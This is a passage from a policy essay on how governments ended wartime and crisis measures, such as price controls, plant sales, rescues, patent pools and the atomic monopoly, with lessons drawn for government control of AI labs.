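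The lapse and revival also gave sellers bad incentives. In July, nobody knew whether the controls would return, so sellers had a reason to sell quickly at the higher price. Once the controls returned, sellers had a reason to hold goods back until they ended again. Removing controls from one group of goods at a time, as supplies recovered, would have given sellers fewer reasons to do either. Officials had begun doing this in 1945, but the fight over renewal came before they had finished.

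The free-market foundation FEE treats the end of price controls as encouraging evidence that government can shrink after a crisis. It is good evidence that government can drop controls almost everyone dislikes, since farmers, manufacturers and shoppers all had reasons to resent price controls by October 1946.

Rent control had more determined defenders. Tenants in controlled homes paid less than the market rent and would have noticed immediately if controls ended. The supply of housing also took longer to increase than the supply of beef. In 1947 Congress exempted new buildings but kept controls on most older ones. It renewed the federal programme several times before letting it end in most of the country in July 1953.

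By then New York State had taken over control of its own rents. Some New York City apartments remain under rules descended from the wartime ones, most of them in buildings from before 1947 with tenants who moved in before July 1971. The city's power to regulate rents depends on a housing emergency, which it must confirm every three years by showing that fewer than 5 percent of rental homes are vacant. A numerical test is much better than leaving the decision to officials' judgement, but the vacancy rate has never been high enough to prevent renewal. A drafter who chooses a number should check how often conditions have met it in the past.

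### Britain's slow removal of controls

Britain removed its controls gradually, partly because shortages of food, fuel and dollars in 1945 left it little choice, and partly because the new Labour government wanted to use some of the controls to plan the economy. Parliament let ministers keep many wartime powers over supplies for another five years, and in 1947 it allowed them to use those powers to raise productivity and exports as well. From 1950 it renewed the powers a year at a time. The Conservatives won the 1951 election after campaigning against controls, but they also renewed the powers for several years.

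In November 1948 Harold Wilson, the minister for trade, announced what the newspapers called a bonfire of controls. It abolished rules that had required about 200,000 licences and permits a year, and a second round followed in March 1949. Removing controls in stages let ministers keep them where goods were still scarce and drop them elsewhere. But ministers took sweets off the ration too early, in April 1949. Demand quickly exceeded supply, and they had to bring rationing back from August until 1953. The government also rationed bread from 1946 to 1948, though it had never done so during the war. Meat was the last food to come off the ration, in July 1954.

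Britain avoided a price jump like the American one of July 1946. The harm from removing controls slowly is harder to measure, because it consisted of queues, paperwork and goods that firms never made. The comparison does not prove that the slower approach was better, since the American economy had much more food and spare capacity to release.

Controls that expired only when the government declared the emergency over could outlast even the shortages. Parliament introduced identity cards under such a law in 1939. In December 1950 a police constable, Harold Muckle, stopped a driver named Clarence Willcock in north London and asked for his card. Willcock refused, and the magistrates convicted him but imposed no punishment. He appealed, arguing that the emergency had ended.

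In *Willcock v Muckle* (1951), the judges upheld the conviction because the government had not declared the emergency over, so the law was still in force. But Lord Goddard, the Lord Chief Justice, criticised the police for routinely demanding identity cards under a law that Parliament had passed for wartime security. His criticism made the law embarrassing to keep. The police largely stopped asking for cards, and the new government abolished them in February 1952. Part of the system survived because the new National Health Service had adopted the wartime register for its patient records.

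Another 1939 law let the government control imports and exports until an official order declared the emergency over. No government ever issued that order, and ministers were still using the law to license arms exports half a century later. In 1990 Parliament removed the expiry clause. An AI export control that ends only when officials say the danger has passed could also outlast that danger, especially if officials find other uses for it.

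### The steel seizure

In April 1952 Truman faced a strike that he thought would cut off steel for the Korean War, so he ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer kept the company presidents in charge as managers for the government. The owners went to court within hours, and the Supreme Court decided *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer* on 2 June, 55 days after the seizure began.

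Six of the nine justices ruled against Truman. Writing for the majority, Justice Hugo Black found that no law authorised the seizure, and that the President could not make law himself. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected a general power to seize plants in labour disputes. Other laws did allow seizures, but Truman had not followed their procedures. In a concurring opinion that courts still use, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress has decided.

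The ruling would have helped the owners of the railroads less. The Army had been running the railroads until ten days earlier, but Truman had seized them under the 1916 law, so he could point to an authorisation from Congress. A court can quickly end an emergency measure that has no legal basis, but one with a sound basis and no end date may be safe from challenge for years.

Truman returned the mills the same day. The workers then went on strike for more than seven weeks, and the settlement gave them higher pay and the companies higher prices. The strike did serious damage, but it came from the dispute that the seizure had postponed. The seizure itself left almost nothing to unwind, partly because the Supreme Court, while it considered the case, let the government keep the mills but barred Sawyer from changing pay or working conditions unless the companies and the union agreed. A judge hearing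 a challenge to an AI order could similarly let the order stand but forbid officials to copy a lab's weights or share its research with competitors until the ruling.

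## How governments sold wartime plants and crisis shareholdings

Truman could return the steel mills in a day because the steel companies still owned them. But the government itself owned many of the factories that made aluminium and synthetic rubber in the Second World War. It had paid for them because private firms would not build so much capacity for demand that might end with the war, and it usually hired a private firm to run each one. These plants had no previous owner to return to, so after the war the government had to find buyers.

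The natural buyer was usually the firm already running the plant. It had trained the staff, knew the machines and often held the patents. Suppose a plant is worth $100 million to its operator but only $70 million to a newcomer, who would have to hire people and pay for licences. In an open auction the operator can win by bidding just above $70 million, so the government gets little more than the newcomer would have paid, and the market loses a possible competitor. A newcomer that expects to lose may not bid at all, and then the operator can pay even less. The operator may also bid high because owning the plant keeps a rival out of the market, so the highest bid may reflect the value of avoiding competition rather than better use of the plant.

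A public computing centre that one AI lab had run for three years would raise the same difficulty. The lab's engineers would know how to keep the machines working, and much of the software would fit only that lab's models.

### The Surplus Property Act of 1944

Congress passed the Surplus Property Act, which governed the sale of war property, in October 1944, almost a year before the war ended. The Act lists 20 objectives. The four that mattered most for factories were to get fair value "as nearly as possible", sell promptly, discourage monopoly and make the best use of the property for war and the common defence.

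These aims conflicted when the government tried to sell a large plant. The existing operator could often pay the most and take over fastest, but selling to it might strengthen a monopoly. A new competitor might need a low price and several years to pay. A plant that the armed forces wanted to keep ready for the next war was worth less to commercial buyers. The Act put the needs of the armed forces first until peace was concluded but did not rank the aims after that, so the officials in charge had to choose among them.

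In the Surplus Property Act of 1944, Congress controlled the sale of wartime plants mainly through procedure. For aluminium, synthetic rubber and six other classes of property, a new Surplus Property Board had to send Congress a plan and then wait 30 days before selling any plant that had cost $5 million or more. The Board could lease the plants for up to five years in the meantime. Before selling any plant that had cost at least $1 million, officials also had to ask the Attorney General whether the sale would violate antitrust law. The Attorney General had 90 days to answer, but the Act did not say that officials had to follow the advice. In his *Statement on Signing the Surplus Property Act of 1944*, President Roosevelt (1944) agreed with the law's objectives but said he was signing it with "considerable reluctance".

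By then the government had made some of the most important decisions. A government that lets one firm run all its plants for four years has largely chosen their future buyer, whatever its disposal law requires. Cain and Neumann (2009), in *Planning for Peace*, argue that the government should have pursued goals such as helping small business and reducing concentration during the mobilisation for war rather than during the return to peace.

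### How aluminium got three producers

The Aluminum Company of America, or Alcoa, was the only American producer of new aluminium from 1909 until Reynolds Metals opened a smelter in 1941. In the mid-1930s, Alcoa supplied about 90 percent of the country's new metal, and imports made up the rest. The government then paid for nine more smelters, with about twice the capacity of Alcoa's own. Alcoa built and ran eight of them, as well as both of the government's plants for alumina, the refined powder from which smelters make the metal. Judge Knox (1950) gives these figures in *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America*, where he also recounts what happened next.

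The government had sued Alcoa in 1937 for monopolising the market. The trial judge cleared the company, but in March 1945 an appeals court ruled that it had an illegal monopoly in aluminium ingot. The court did not order a break-up, because the government was about to dispose of its own plants and nobody could say what remedy the industry would need until that was done. The court wrote that "dissolution is not a penalty but a remedy", so Alcoa knew that the more competition the sales created, the weaker the case for breaking it up.

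Alcoa still held leases on seven of the government's largest plants, and most had two or three years to run. Either side could end the leases with 60 days' notice if average output fell below 40 percent of capacity over six months. Output fell just below that level in the six months to July 1945, and the government gave notice on 30 August. It offered Alcoa short leases to keep the workers employed until new operators arrived. Alcoa refused, though it agreed to leave its equipment and materials in place. Without the output clause, the government might have had to wait until 1948 for some of the plants, and other buyers could have lost interest by then. A contract for an AI computing centre could include a similar termination clause, based on how much of the capacity the government was still using.

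Alcoa supported a disposal plan, drafted by an official after talks with the company, under which the government would have sold it two smelters and an alumina plant and leased it another. Officials would also have recommended that the court find no violation as long as Alcoa made no more than 75 percent of the country's aluminium. The Surplus Property Board rejected the plan in September 1945. The next month Alcoa offered to lease the Hurricane Creek alumina plant in Arkansas on better financial terms than the government later got from Reynolds. The Justice Department objected that the lease would reinforce Alcoa's monopoly, and the government turned the offer down.

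Patents were a harder obstacle. Hurricane Creek could use low-grade Arkansas ore only with a process that Alcoa had patented. In January 1946, Stuart Symington, who ran the disposal programme, complained publicly that Alcoa was using its patents to obstruct the lease to Reynolds. He also said that another metals company had lost interest after Alcoa refused to let it inspect the plant's operating records. Four days later, Alcoa offered a free licence for the alumina patents. Negotiations over the other patents lasted until October 1948, more than two years after the new operators moved in. The government could have avoided much of this if, when it was paying for the plants in 1941, it had settled the terms for later operators.

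The free licence also had a condition that officials did not mention when they praised Alcoa's generosity. Anyone who used the patents and improved the process had to let Alcoa use the improvement free of charge, while Alcoa could keep its own discoveries to itself. Knox thought this discouraged licensees such as Reynolds from doing research, and he made the condition unenforceable. He noted that Alcoa had 762 people in its research department in 1949, while its two rivals together had about 88. The condition can explain only part of that gap, because Alcoa was also much larger and older. A similar condition could do more damage in AI, where methods change faster than they did in alumina refining.

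The government leased plants first and sold them later. Reynolds took Hurricane Creek and a smelter at Jones Mills on a five-year lease. According to TIME, the rent for the smelter, which had cost $29 million, started at $535,000 a year and could double. The industrialist Henry Kaiser leased an alumina plant, a smelter and a rolling mill in 1946. His company bought all three in 1949 for $36 million, TIME reported, although they had cost $90 million to build. Reynolds bought its main plants that December. For the major plants, each company paid 5 percent down and had 25 years to pay the rest at 4 percent interest. The companies could also pay in aluminium for the government's stockpile.

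| Producer | Smelting capacity around the start of 1950 (million pounds a year) | Share | Capacity in former government plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcoa | 740 | 51% | None |
| Reynolds | 450 | 31% | 292 |
| Kaiser | 265 | 18% | 265 |

Former government plants made up about 38 percent of the industry's capacity, and without them Kaiser would not have been in the business. Knox estimated that the two companies paid about $73 million less for the plants they bought in 1949 than the plants were worth, a considerable cost for this competition. But Alcoa had also received public help. Wartime tax rules let it write off $225 million of new equipment quickly, which saved it about $139 million in tax.

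The new firms were not fully independent. Kaiser bought 92 percent of its ore from Alcoa in its first three years, and its production costs were about 10 percent higher. Both companies also relied on Alcoa at the start to sell or lend them alumina and metal, because they could not make enough for their own factories. Alcoa may have helped partly because a judge was going to examine its conduct. A new AI firm set up with surplus government chips might similarly need access to an older lab's models for a year or two, and the older lab would have less reason to cooperate if no court were reviewing its conduct.

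Some plants did not go to a new competitor. Four of the nine smelters had depended on expensive electricity, and the government turned them over to other uses or kept them idle. Alcoa was the only serious bidder for a fifth, the St. Lawrence plant in New York. The plant had cost $20 million. Appraisers valued it at $13.5 million, officials asked for $8.2 million, and Alcoa bought it for its original offer of $5 million. The Justice Department opposed the sale on antitrust grounds, but the military wanted the capacity. Knox allowed the sale because cheap power was so scarce in the area that the purchase would raise Alcoa's total output by only about 3 million pounds a year.

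By the time Knox decided on the remedy in 1950, the disposal programme had made a break-up less necessary and more difficult. Alcoa now had two profitable competitors. A third, carved out of Alcoa, would have had to compete with firms that had bought their plants at what Knox called "give-away" prices. He left Alcoa whole but ordered its shareholders to choose between their shares in Alcoa and those in Aluminium Limited, a large Canadian producer that the same families controlled. For five years he also kept the right to order further remedies, in case Reynolds and Kaiser turned out to be weak. In *United States v. Aluminum Company of America* (1957), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York refused to extend that period.

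The sales also imposed a defence obligation with an end date. Kaiser had to maintain the full capacity of its alumina plant until July 1964, unless the Secretary of Defense released the company from this duty earlier. The plant could make almost three times as much alumina as Kaiser needed, but maintaining the idle capacity cost only a little over $100,000 a year.

Aluminium is probably the best example of a government using the end of an emergency to create competition. This worked because the government owned modern plants that it could give to other companies, and demand was growing quickly enough to support three producers. A government that had only directed private AI labs, without paying for any computing capacity of its own, would have nothing comparable to sell.

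### Synthetic rubber

Japan's conquests in early 1942 cut the United States off from most of its natural rubber. The government built a synthetic rubber industry almost from nothing and hired rubber, oil and chemical companies to run it. In December 1941 the largest rubber companies and Standard Oil of New Jersey had agreed to share their patents and technical knowledge. The agreement let several firms build similar plants at once, and by 1944 the country was making more than 700,000 tons of synthetic rubber a year.

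Sharing knowledge was an obvious advantage during the war but made less sense afterwards. Solo (1958), in *Synthetic Rubber*, a study for the Senate, pointed out the shortcomings of this arrangement, in which industry did the research and the government paid. A firm that must give each discovery to its rivals has little reason to spend its own money looking for one. Knox had the same objection to Alcoa's patent licence.

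The government kept the rubber plants much longer than the aluminium plants. In the Rubber Act of 1948, Congress declared that "a free, competitive synthetic-rubber industry" would best serve the country's security. But Congress also wanted enough capacity for an emergency, and nobody knew whether private owners would keep the plants open once cheap natural rubber returned. The Korean War then made a sale look risky. In 1953 the government still owned 28 plants, which made nearly all the country's synthetic rubber.

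Congress set the terms of sale in the Rubber Producing Facilities Disposal Act of August 1953, which opened by declaring that selling the plants was consistent with national security (U.S. Code, 2014). A temporary commission negotiated with bidders and then had to recommend the sales to Congress as a group. It had to find that the government would receive full fair value and that each sale was consistent with national security. The recommended plants together had to be able to make at least 500,000 tons of general-purpose rubber and 43,000 tons of butyl rubber a year, about two-thirds of total capacity. This rule kept the commission from selling only a few attractive plants and leaving the country short of rubber.

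Either house of Congress could block the sales within 60 days, and neither did. Congress has not been able to use a one-house veto since *Chadha*, but it could still require a waiting period, as it did in 1944, or a vote of approval.

The companies took over most of the plants in April 1955, almost ten years after the war. TIME reported that the 27 plants then for sale had cost $500 million but, after years of depreciation, had a book value of only $160 million. It also cited a reported asking price of $350 million early in the process. The buyers paid more than book value but much less than the original cost, so the sale made a profit on the first measure despite a large loss on the second. A law that requires "fair value" should say how officials should calculate it.

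Many of the buyers of the rubber plants were the wartime operators or their partners. Goodrich and U.S. Rubber, the rubber companies that had run the large plants at Port Neches, Texas, each formed a joint company with an oil firm to buy them. The result was still more competitive than a sale to one operator would have been, because the government had divided the work among several companies from the beginning and so had several experienced firms to choose from. In aluminium, it had taken three years of argument over patents and a large discount to get a second and third producer.

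The contracts included a national security clause requiring buyers to keep the plants available for rubber production for ten years. Because the clause still had to be enforced after the commission closed, *Executive Order 10678*, from 1956, made separate arrangements for administering it. The order transferred the sale contracts and the remaining business to another agency, the Federal Facilities Corporation. A few plants took longer to sell, and Congress had to pass further laws for them in 1955 and 1956.

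### The rescues of 2008

During the 2008 financial crisis, the U.S. government took control of some of the country's largest companies to keep them from collapsing. It sold two of its biggest holdings within about five years but kept control of two others, the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

| Company | Government's position | Start | End | Financial result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
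| General Motors | 61 percent of the shares | July 2009, after loans from December 2008 | December 2013 | Loss of about $10.5 billion |
| AIG | Up to 92 percent of the shares | September 2008 | December 2012 | Gain of about $22.7 billion, including the Federal Reserve's loans |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Legal control, preferred shares and a right to buy 79.9 percent of the ordinary shares | September 2008 | Still under control in January 2026 | $191 billion paid in, about $301 billion received by 2019 |

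The Treasury put $49.5 billion into General Motors and said from the start that it wanted to sell its shares as soon as practicable. It sold a large part of them at $33 a share when the company returned to the stock market in November 2010. To break even, it would have needed to sell the rest at around $50, but the price fell. Rather than wait for a recovery, the Treasury announced in December 2012 that it would sell its remaining shares within 12 to 15 months, and it finished in 12. The loss in the table leaves out the jobs and tax revenue that the rescue may have saved.

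The rescue of the insurer AIG was larger, but the government sold its stake more easily. The Federal Reserve first lent AIG $85 billion, and the government took a right to 79.9 percent of the company in return. Later support brought the total commitment to about $182 billion. AIG sold subsidiaries to repay its loans, and the Treasury sold its shares in six rounds between May 2011 and December 2012. Spreading out the sales reduced the risk of selling all the shares when the price was low, and each round gave officials a market price to refer to in the next.

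Litigation over the AIG rescue continued for more than four years after the government sold its last share. A large AIG shareholder sued over the terms of the rescue, and in 2015 a judge ruled that the Federal Reserve had no power to demand shares in return for its loan. The judge awarded no damages, however, because the shareholders would have lost everything without the loan. An appeals court threw out the case in 2017.

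Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from banks and guarantee them for investors. On 6 September 2008 their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, put both into conservatorship, taking over the powers of their directors and shareholders to restore the companies to health. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson called the arrangement a "time out" while politicians decided what to do with the companies. The regulator said the conservatorship would end when they were safe and solvent again, but nobody set a date.

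The terms of the rescue then made recovery harder. At first the companies owed the Treasury a dividend of 10 percent a year on the money it had put in. In August 2012 the Treasury and the regulator changed this to nearly all of the companies' profits. Both companies became very profitable soon afterwards. The Treasury received more than it had put in, but the agreements did not count dividends as repayment, so the companies still owed the original amount. They also could not build the capital they needed to leave government control.

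From 2019 the Treasury let Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac keep more of their profits, but its own claim on them grew by the same amount. If Fannie Mae kept $10 billion, the amount the Treasury could claim ahead of other shareholders also rose by $10 billion. The retained profits made the companies safer, but private investors had no better idea of what the shares would be worth after a release. In 2021 the Supreme Court rejected the shareholders' main challenge to the 2012 terms, ruling that the regulator had acted within its powers as conservator.

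The results differed in large part because officials faced different decisions. To leave General Motors or AIG, the Treasury only had to sell shares on a stock exchange. Releasing Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also requires deciding whether the government will back about half of the country's mortgages, and a mistake could raise the cost of buying a home. Congress has debated this many times without reaching agreement. Meanwhile, the companies work well enough under government control, and their profits have been useful to the Treasury.

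A government can also find new uses for companies while it controls them. In January 2026, more than 17 years after the conservatorship began, President Trump directed Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy $200 billion of mortgage bonds to bring down mortgage rates. The only firm date in the arrangement is September 2028, when the Treasury's right to buy 79.9 percent of the ordinary shares at almost no cost expires. That date may force a decision about the shares, but the conservatorship could continue without them.

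An AI lab under government control could end up in either position. If it were one of several suppliers, the state could simply sell its shares. If the armed forces and other agencies had come to depend on that lab alone, officials would first have to agree on who would guarantee the service after the sale, and a plan for selling the shares would be of little use until they had.

### Intel and MP Materials

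The published terms of the government's 2025 stakes in Intel and MP Materials don't set a date for selling them. They also don't include a requirement that the government try to sell, like the one in the House bill to renew the Defense Production Act.

The Intel deal does have a clause about keeping capacity. The government received a five-year right to buy another 5 percent of the company at $20 a share, but only if Intel's stake in its contract chipmaking business falls below 51 percent. In early November 2026 the government's existing shares were worth about $55 each, so a spin-off would have let it buy more at well under half their value, at the expense of the other owners. This discourages Intel from separating its factories from the rest of the company. Like Kaiser's promise to maintain its alumina plant, the clause expires on a known date, but the shareholding that came with it has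 no end date.

The Congressional Research Service reports that the Defense Department's purchase of preferred shares in MP Materials could make it the company's largest shareholder. Some members of Congress have asked for the purchase's legal basis. Together with the rights that came with them, the shares could give the department about 15 percent of the company. The department also guaranteed MP Materials a price of at least $110 a kilogram for its main rare-earth product for ten years. If the market price is $70, the department pays the company the other $40. It also promised to secure buyers for a planned factory's magnets for ten years.

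Selling the shares would therefore end only part of the government's role, because the price guarantee would continue. No such guarantee remained when the Treasury sold its last General Motors shares. The department would also have reason to sell before the guarantee expires, since buyers would pay more for a company with a guaranteed income. Until it sells, the department gains as a shareholder from a guarantee that it pays for as a customer.

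Selling the government's Intel shares would be mechanically simple because they trade every day. Officials could do what the Treasury did with General Motors: announce a period of 12 to 15 months, sell in stages and accept the market price. But the Treasury was embarrassed to own its General Motors shares and wanted to be rid of them. The current administration has presented the Intel stake as a good investment, and there are proposals for similar stakes in AI firms. An administration that is proud of its shares is unlikely to set itself a deadline for selling them, so Congress would have to set one or the purchase agreement would have to include one.

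## Undoing consolidation and state monopolies

Selling a government's shares in a company does not by itself restore competition. If security policy has gathered an industry's patents, factories or knowledge into one organisation, someone has to divide them among organisations that can survive separately. The United States faced this problem in radio and aircraft after the First World War and in atomic energy after the Second. It also tried to break up Japan's largest business groups.

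### How the Navy helped create RCA

When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, the government banned private commercial radio and put the Navy in charge of the stations. It later promised to protect military contractors against patent suits so that they could use whatever inventions they needed. Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels wanted the government to keep radio permanently, but he could not persuade Congress, and the owners got their stations back on 1 March 1920.

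By then, naval officers had helped create a private monopoly, as *The Navy and the Radio Corporation of America* (Howeth, 1963) describes. In early 1919 the British Marconi company offered General Electric just over $3 million for 24 Alexanderson alternators, the best transmitters for sending messages across oceans, and wanted exclusive use of the technology. Two officers, William Bullard and Stanford Hooper, feared that Britain would dominate radio as it already dominated undersea cables. In April they persuaded General Electric's directors to break off the talks. General Electric had spent more than $1 million on a device that now had no buyer, so it agreed to start its own radio company.

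General Electric bought out the British shareholders in Marconi's American subsidiary and incorporated the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) in October 1919. RCA's articles required its directors to be American and limited foreigners to 20 percent of the stock. RCA then exchanged patent licences with General Electric, AT&T and the electrical manufacturer Westinghouse. By 1921 it held or could use more than 2,000 patents, according to *The Anti Commons Revisited* (Barnett, 2016).

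Barnett disputes historians' usual account that the Navy rescued radio from a deadlock in which Marconi and the inventor Lee De Forest held patents that blocked each other's vacuum tubes. In April 1919 the two sides had already arranged for another manufacturer to make tubes for De Forest and for Marconi to distribute them. On his account, the Navy replaced this private settlement with another that it preferred. His argument is persuasive about the patents, but the Navy was mainly worried about foreign control. Without RCA, the likely result was a dominant British company rather than open competition.

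RCA had no public charter that the government could let expire. A draft agreement would have committed the Navy to ask Congress for an official monopoly, but Daniels would not sign it without consulting others, and General Electric went ahead alone. Antitrust law was therefore the government's main way to undo what Navy officers had encouraged.

### Taking RCA apart

The Federal Trade Commission investigated RCA for four years in the 1920s but left the monopoly in place. Smaller manufacturers kept opposing it because they needed RCA's patents to make radios. A patent suit could cost $100,000 or more, according to Time's *RPA v. RCA*, so their organiser, the former reporter Oswald Schuette, campaigned in Congress and the newspapers instead of suing.

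Time's *Deals in Radio* reported that in the spring of 1930 General Electric and Westinghouse gave RCA patents and factories in return for a majority of its stock. The Justice Department sued soon afterward. The deal had tightened the two companies' control, but it also made a separation easier because RCA could now make its own radios instead of selling those its partners made.

The companies denied any violation but settled in November 1932, just as the trial was due to begin. The settlement, *United States v. Radio Corporation of America et al* (1932), was a consent decree, an agreement that a court can enforce as an order. It set a different deadline for each kind of tie.

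| Deadline | What the companies had to do |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Stop treating the licences in eight agreements as exclusive |
| 10 days | Remove General Electric's and Westinghouse's people from RCA's boards, except two who could stay for up to five months |
| 3 months | Give about half of the two companies' common shares in RCA to their own shareholders |
| 2½ years | Renegotiate agreements with foreign companies or face a trial over them |
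| 3 years | Dispose of the remaining shares |

Until General Electric and Westinghouse had disposed of their RCA shares, they had to let RCA's executive committee vote those shares on ordinary business. They also could not knowingly sell more than 150,000 common shares to any one buyer, which kept a new owner from taking their place. General Electric's shareholders received one RCA share for every six General Electric shares they held, according to *General Electric Gives Up RCA Stock* (1932). Distributing shares this way required no buyer, which was a considerable advantage during the Depression. If several AI labs merged under a security order, their owners could separate them in the same way.

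Separating the shareholdings did not end RCA's power over patents, because RCA could still license a very large collection of them. The government sued again in the 1950s. TIME reported that RCA agreed in 1958 to put about 100 colour television patents into a royalty-free pool and to license at least 12,000 others free of charge. This came 26 years after the agreement to divide the ownership.

Companies can also come to depend on the terms of a break-up. In 1942 the Justice Department asked the court in *United States v. Radio Corporation of America* to cancel the decree because it no longer thought the decree served the public interest. Judge Maris noted that the defendants vigorously opposed the request, even though they had signed the decree only to avoid a trial. The decree stayed in force until October 1985, and General Electric bought RCA the following year.

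### The aircraft patent pool

The First World War also produced an aircraft patent pool that lasted 58 years. The Wright brothers had patented a way of keeping an aircraft level by twisting its wings. Another pioneer, Glenn Curtiss, used wing flaps, and the Wrights sued him in 1909, claiming that their patent covered flaps too. *Property Rights, Progress, and the Aircraft Patent Agreement* (Bittlingmayer, 1988) reports that by early 1917 the Wright company's successor was demanding $1,000 an aircraft from manufacturers, and that some hesitated to take military contracts. Congress then set aside $1 million to buy or condemn the patents, and under that threat the companies agreed to pool them.

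Any responsible manufacturer could join the patent pool. Members paid $200 for each aircraft they built, of which $135 went to the Wright company, $40 to Curtiss and $25 to the association that ran the pool. In return, they could use all of one another's aircraft patents, including future ones. Most patents carried no extra charge, but arbitrators could award royalties for exceptional inventions. A member could leave, but the patents it had contributed stayed in the pool.

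In *The myth of the early aviation patent hold-up* (2015), Katznelson and Howells argue that officials invented the story of a deadlock to justify the pool, and that the government used its power as the main customer to push royalties down. At least 52 new manufacturers entered the industry in 1910 alone, while the lawsuit was going on, so the patent did not stop others from building aircraft. But the manufacturers' fears had some basis, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1918 that patent owners could sue government contractors, and Congress had to change the law that July to protect the contractors.

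Whoever is right about 1917, the original reason for the pool had disappeared by 1933. The Wright and Curtiss companies had merged in 1929. Curtiss's patent, the later of the two, had expired, and each company had received the $2 million maximum in royalties. The pool continued because few people with any influence wanted to end it. Members used one another's patents for free, and low royalties suited the government, which bought most of the aircraft. Radio manufacturers outside RCA's group had complained constantly, but aircraft manufacturers outside the pool could join it.

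Officials investigated the pool at least 20 times between 1917 and 1935, according to one of its representatives, and a presidential commission called it "the very antithesis of monopoly". But investigators mostly examined whether the pool was an illegal trust rather than whether the country still needed it. A five-year limit like the one on voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act would have raised the question of need in 1922.

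The Justice Department finally sued in 1972. In its complaint, *United States of America v. Manufacturers Aircraft Association, Inc* (1972), the department argued that the patent pool discouraged research and made it harder for outside inventors to sell their ideas. The eight largest manufacturers, all members of the pool, had done 88 percent of the industry's work in 1966. The court entered the judgment ending the pool on 12 November 1975, 57 years after the 1918 armistice.

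Bittlingmayer doubts that the pool did much harm. Douglas supplied 93 percent of the aircraft that American passenger airlines were using in 1944 but only 27 percent in 1965, so the members clearly competed for customers. The pool contained only about 8 percent of the new aerospace patents from 1968 to 1972, though he admits that these may have been the valuable ones. It seems to have broken one of nine licensing rules that the Justice Department later abandoned, so it might have survived if the lawsuit had come ten years later.

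### The atomic monopoly

The state held a monopoly in atomic energy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, the owner of all the country's fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium used in bombs and reactors. The Commission also owned nearly all the plants that produced this material, and private firms worked there only as contractors. Congress dismantled this monopoly over the course of half a century.

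| Year | What private firms gained | What the government kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | Ownership of reactors, under licence | The fuel, which it leased to them |
| 1964 | Ownership of the fuel, compulsory from mid-1973 | Enrichment, which makes uranium usable as fuel |
| 1998 | Ownership of the enrichment business | The enrichment plants and the cost of cleaning up past contamination |

The opening of nuclear power to private firms in 1954 created a new industry because power companies wanted reactors and could pay for them. But the two firms that became the leading reactor suppliers had already worked for the government. Westinghouse had built the reactor for the first nuclear submarine, and General Electric had run the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington State. Congress had tried to help newcomers by requiring owners of important patents to license them to others for a limited period,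 but the licences did not give newcomers the years of experience that these two firms already had.

Secrecy rules outlasted the monopoly. The 1946 Act created a category called Restricted Data for information about atomic weapons and the production and use of fissionable material. This information is secret from the moment it exists, whoever discovers it, until officials release it. The 1954 Act let companies see some of it if their staff had security clearances. Officials later published much of what they knew about reactors but were much stricter about enrichment. In 2001 the Energy Department classified parts of a laser enrichment method as Restricted Data, although a private Australian company had developed it. A similar rule for frontier AI could let officials classify a lab's new discoveries long after the government had returned the lab's model.

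The government also had to help with accident liability before private owners would build reactors. Insurers would cover only $60 million of damage for each plant, while a 1957 study for the Commission estimated that the worst accident could cause up to $7 billion of property damage. That year Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government cover and limited total claims to the combined $560 million. The Act was supposed to last ten years, but Congress has renewed it repeatedly, most recently in 2024, and it now runs until the end of 2065. Reactor operators have since replaced the government's money with a shared fund, but their liability is still capped.

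The government also kept the laboratories. Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Argonne, which grew out of the wartime bomb project, still belong to the Energy Department, although contractors run them. The country still had nuclear weapons to maintain, and few private buyers would have paid for basic research they could not sell.

### The sale of the enrichment business

Congress moved uranium enrichment into a government corporation, USEC, in 1993. The government sold all its shares to the public in July 1998 and received about $1.9 billion, including money the corporation borrowed. The sale turned a state monopoly into a private one, because nobody else enriched uranium commercially in the United States until 2010.

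The new company also had a conflict of interest. It was the government's sole agent for buying uranium from dismantled Russian warheads, under a programme meant to keep bomb material out of dangerous hands. The economist Joseph Stiglitz, who had advised President Clinton, opposed the sale partly because the company could earn more by enriching its own uranium than by buying Russia's. A private owner would therefore have reason to buy as little Russian uranium as possible.

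The government tried to protect the country's enrichment capacity, as it had when it sold its aluminium and rubber plants. USEC promised to run both of its plants until 2005, but an exception let it close one if its credit rating fell below investment grade. The rating fell in 2000, and USEC stopped enriching uranium at its Ohio plant in 2001. An obligation that ends when the company gets into financial trouble is of little use, because that is when a plant is most likely to close.

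USEC's plants used an old process that needed far more electricity than the centrifuges its European competitors had moved to. USEC closed its last plant in 2013 and filed for bankruptcy in March 2014. The only commercial enrichment plant left in the country belonged to a European company and was restricted to peaceful uses, so the weapons programme had lost its domestic source of newly enriched uranium. The Energy Department has since paid USEC's successor, Centrus, to build centrifuges. The government had sold the business without finding another way to meet the security need that had led it to own the plants.

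### Japan's business groups

The zaibatsu were groups of Japanese companies that wealthy families controlled through holding companies. The war economy strengthened them, and the share of Japan's corporate capital held by the four largest (Mitsui, Mitsubishi, Sumitomo and Yasuda) rose from about 10 percent in 1937 to about 25 percent by the end of the war. American officials thought this concentration had supported Japanese militarism, and in September 1945 President Truman told the occupation authorities to break the groups up.

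The authorities first had a special commission take over the holding companies' shares. The families received government bonds that they could not sell for ten years, and inflation soon made the bonds almost worthless. The commission sold the shares widely, often to employees and local residents. In 1947 the occupation ordered the trading companies of Mitsui and Mitsubishi to dissolve. Mitsui's split into more than 200 firms and Mitsubishi's into about 140.

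In December 1947 the Japanese parliament, under American pressure, passed a deconcentration law to break up large operating companies. The commission designated 325 companies under the law in February 1948. It ordered changes at 18 of them and split only 11.

American policy had changed in the meantime. American taxpayers were supporting the Japanese economy, the Cold War had begun, and critics in business and Congress said the programme was close to socialism. In January 1948 the Army Secretary, Kenneth Royall, called for a self-sufficient Japan that could resist communism. A review board of five Americans arrived that spring and set a much stricter test for splitting up a company. The commission removed most companies from its list and never used the law on the big banks.

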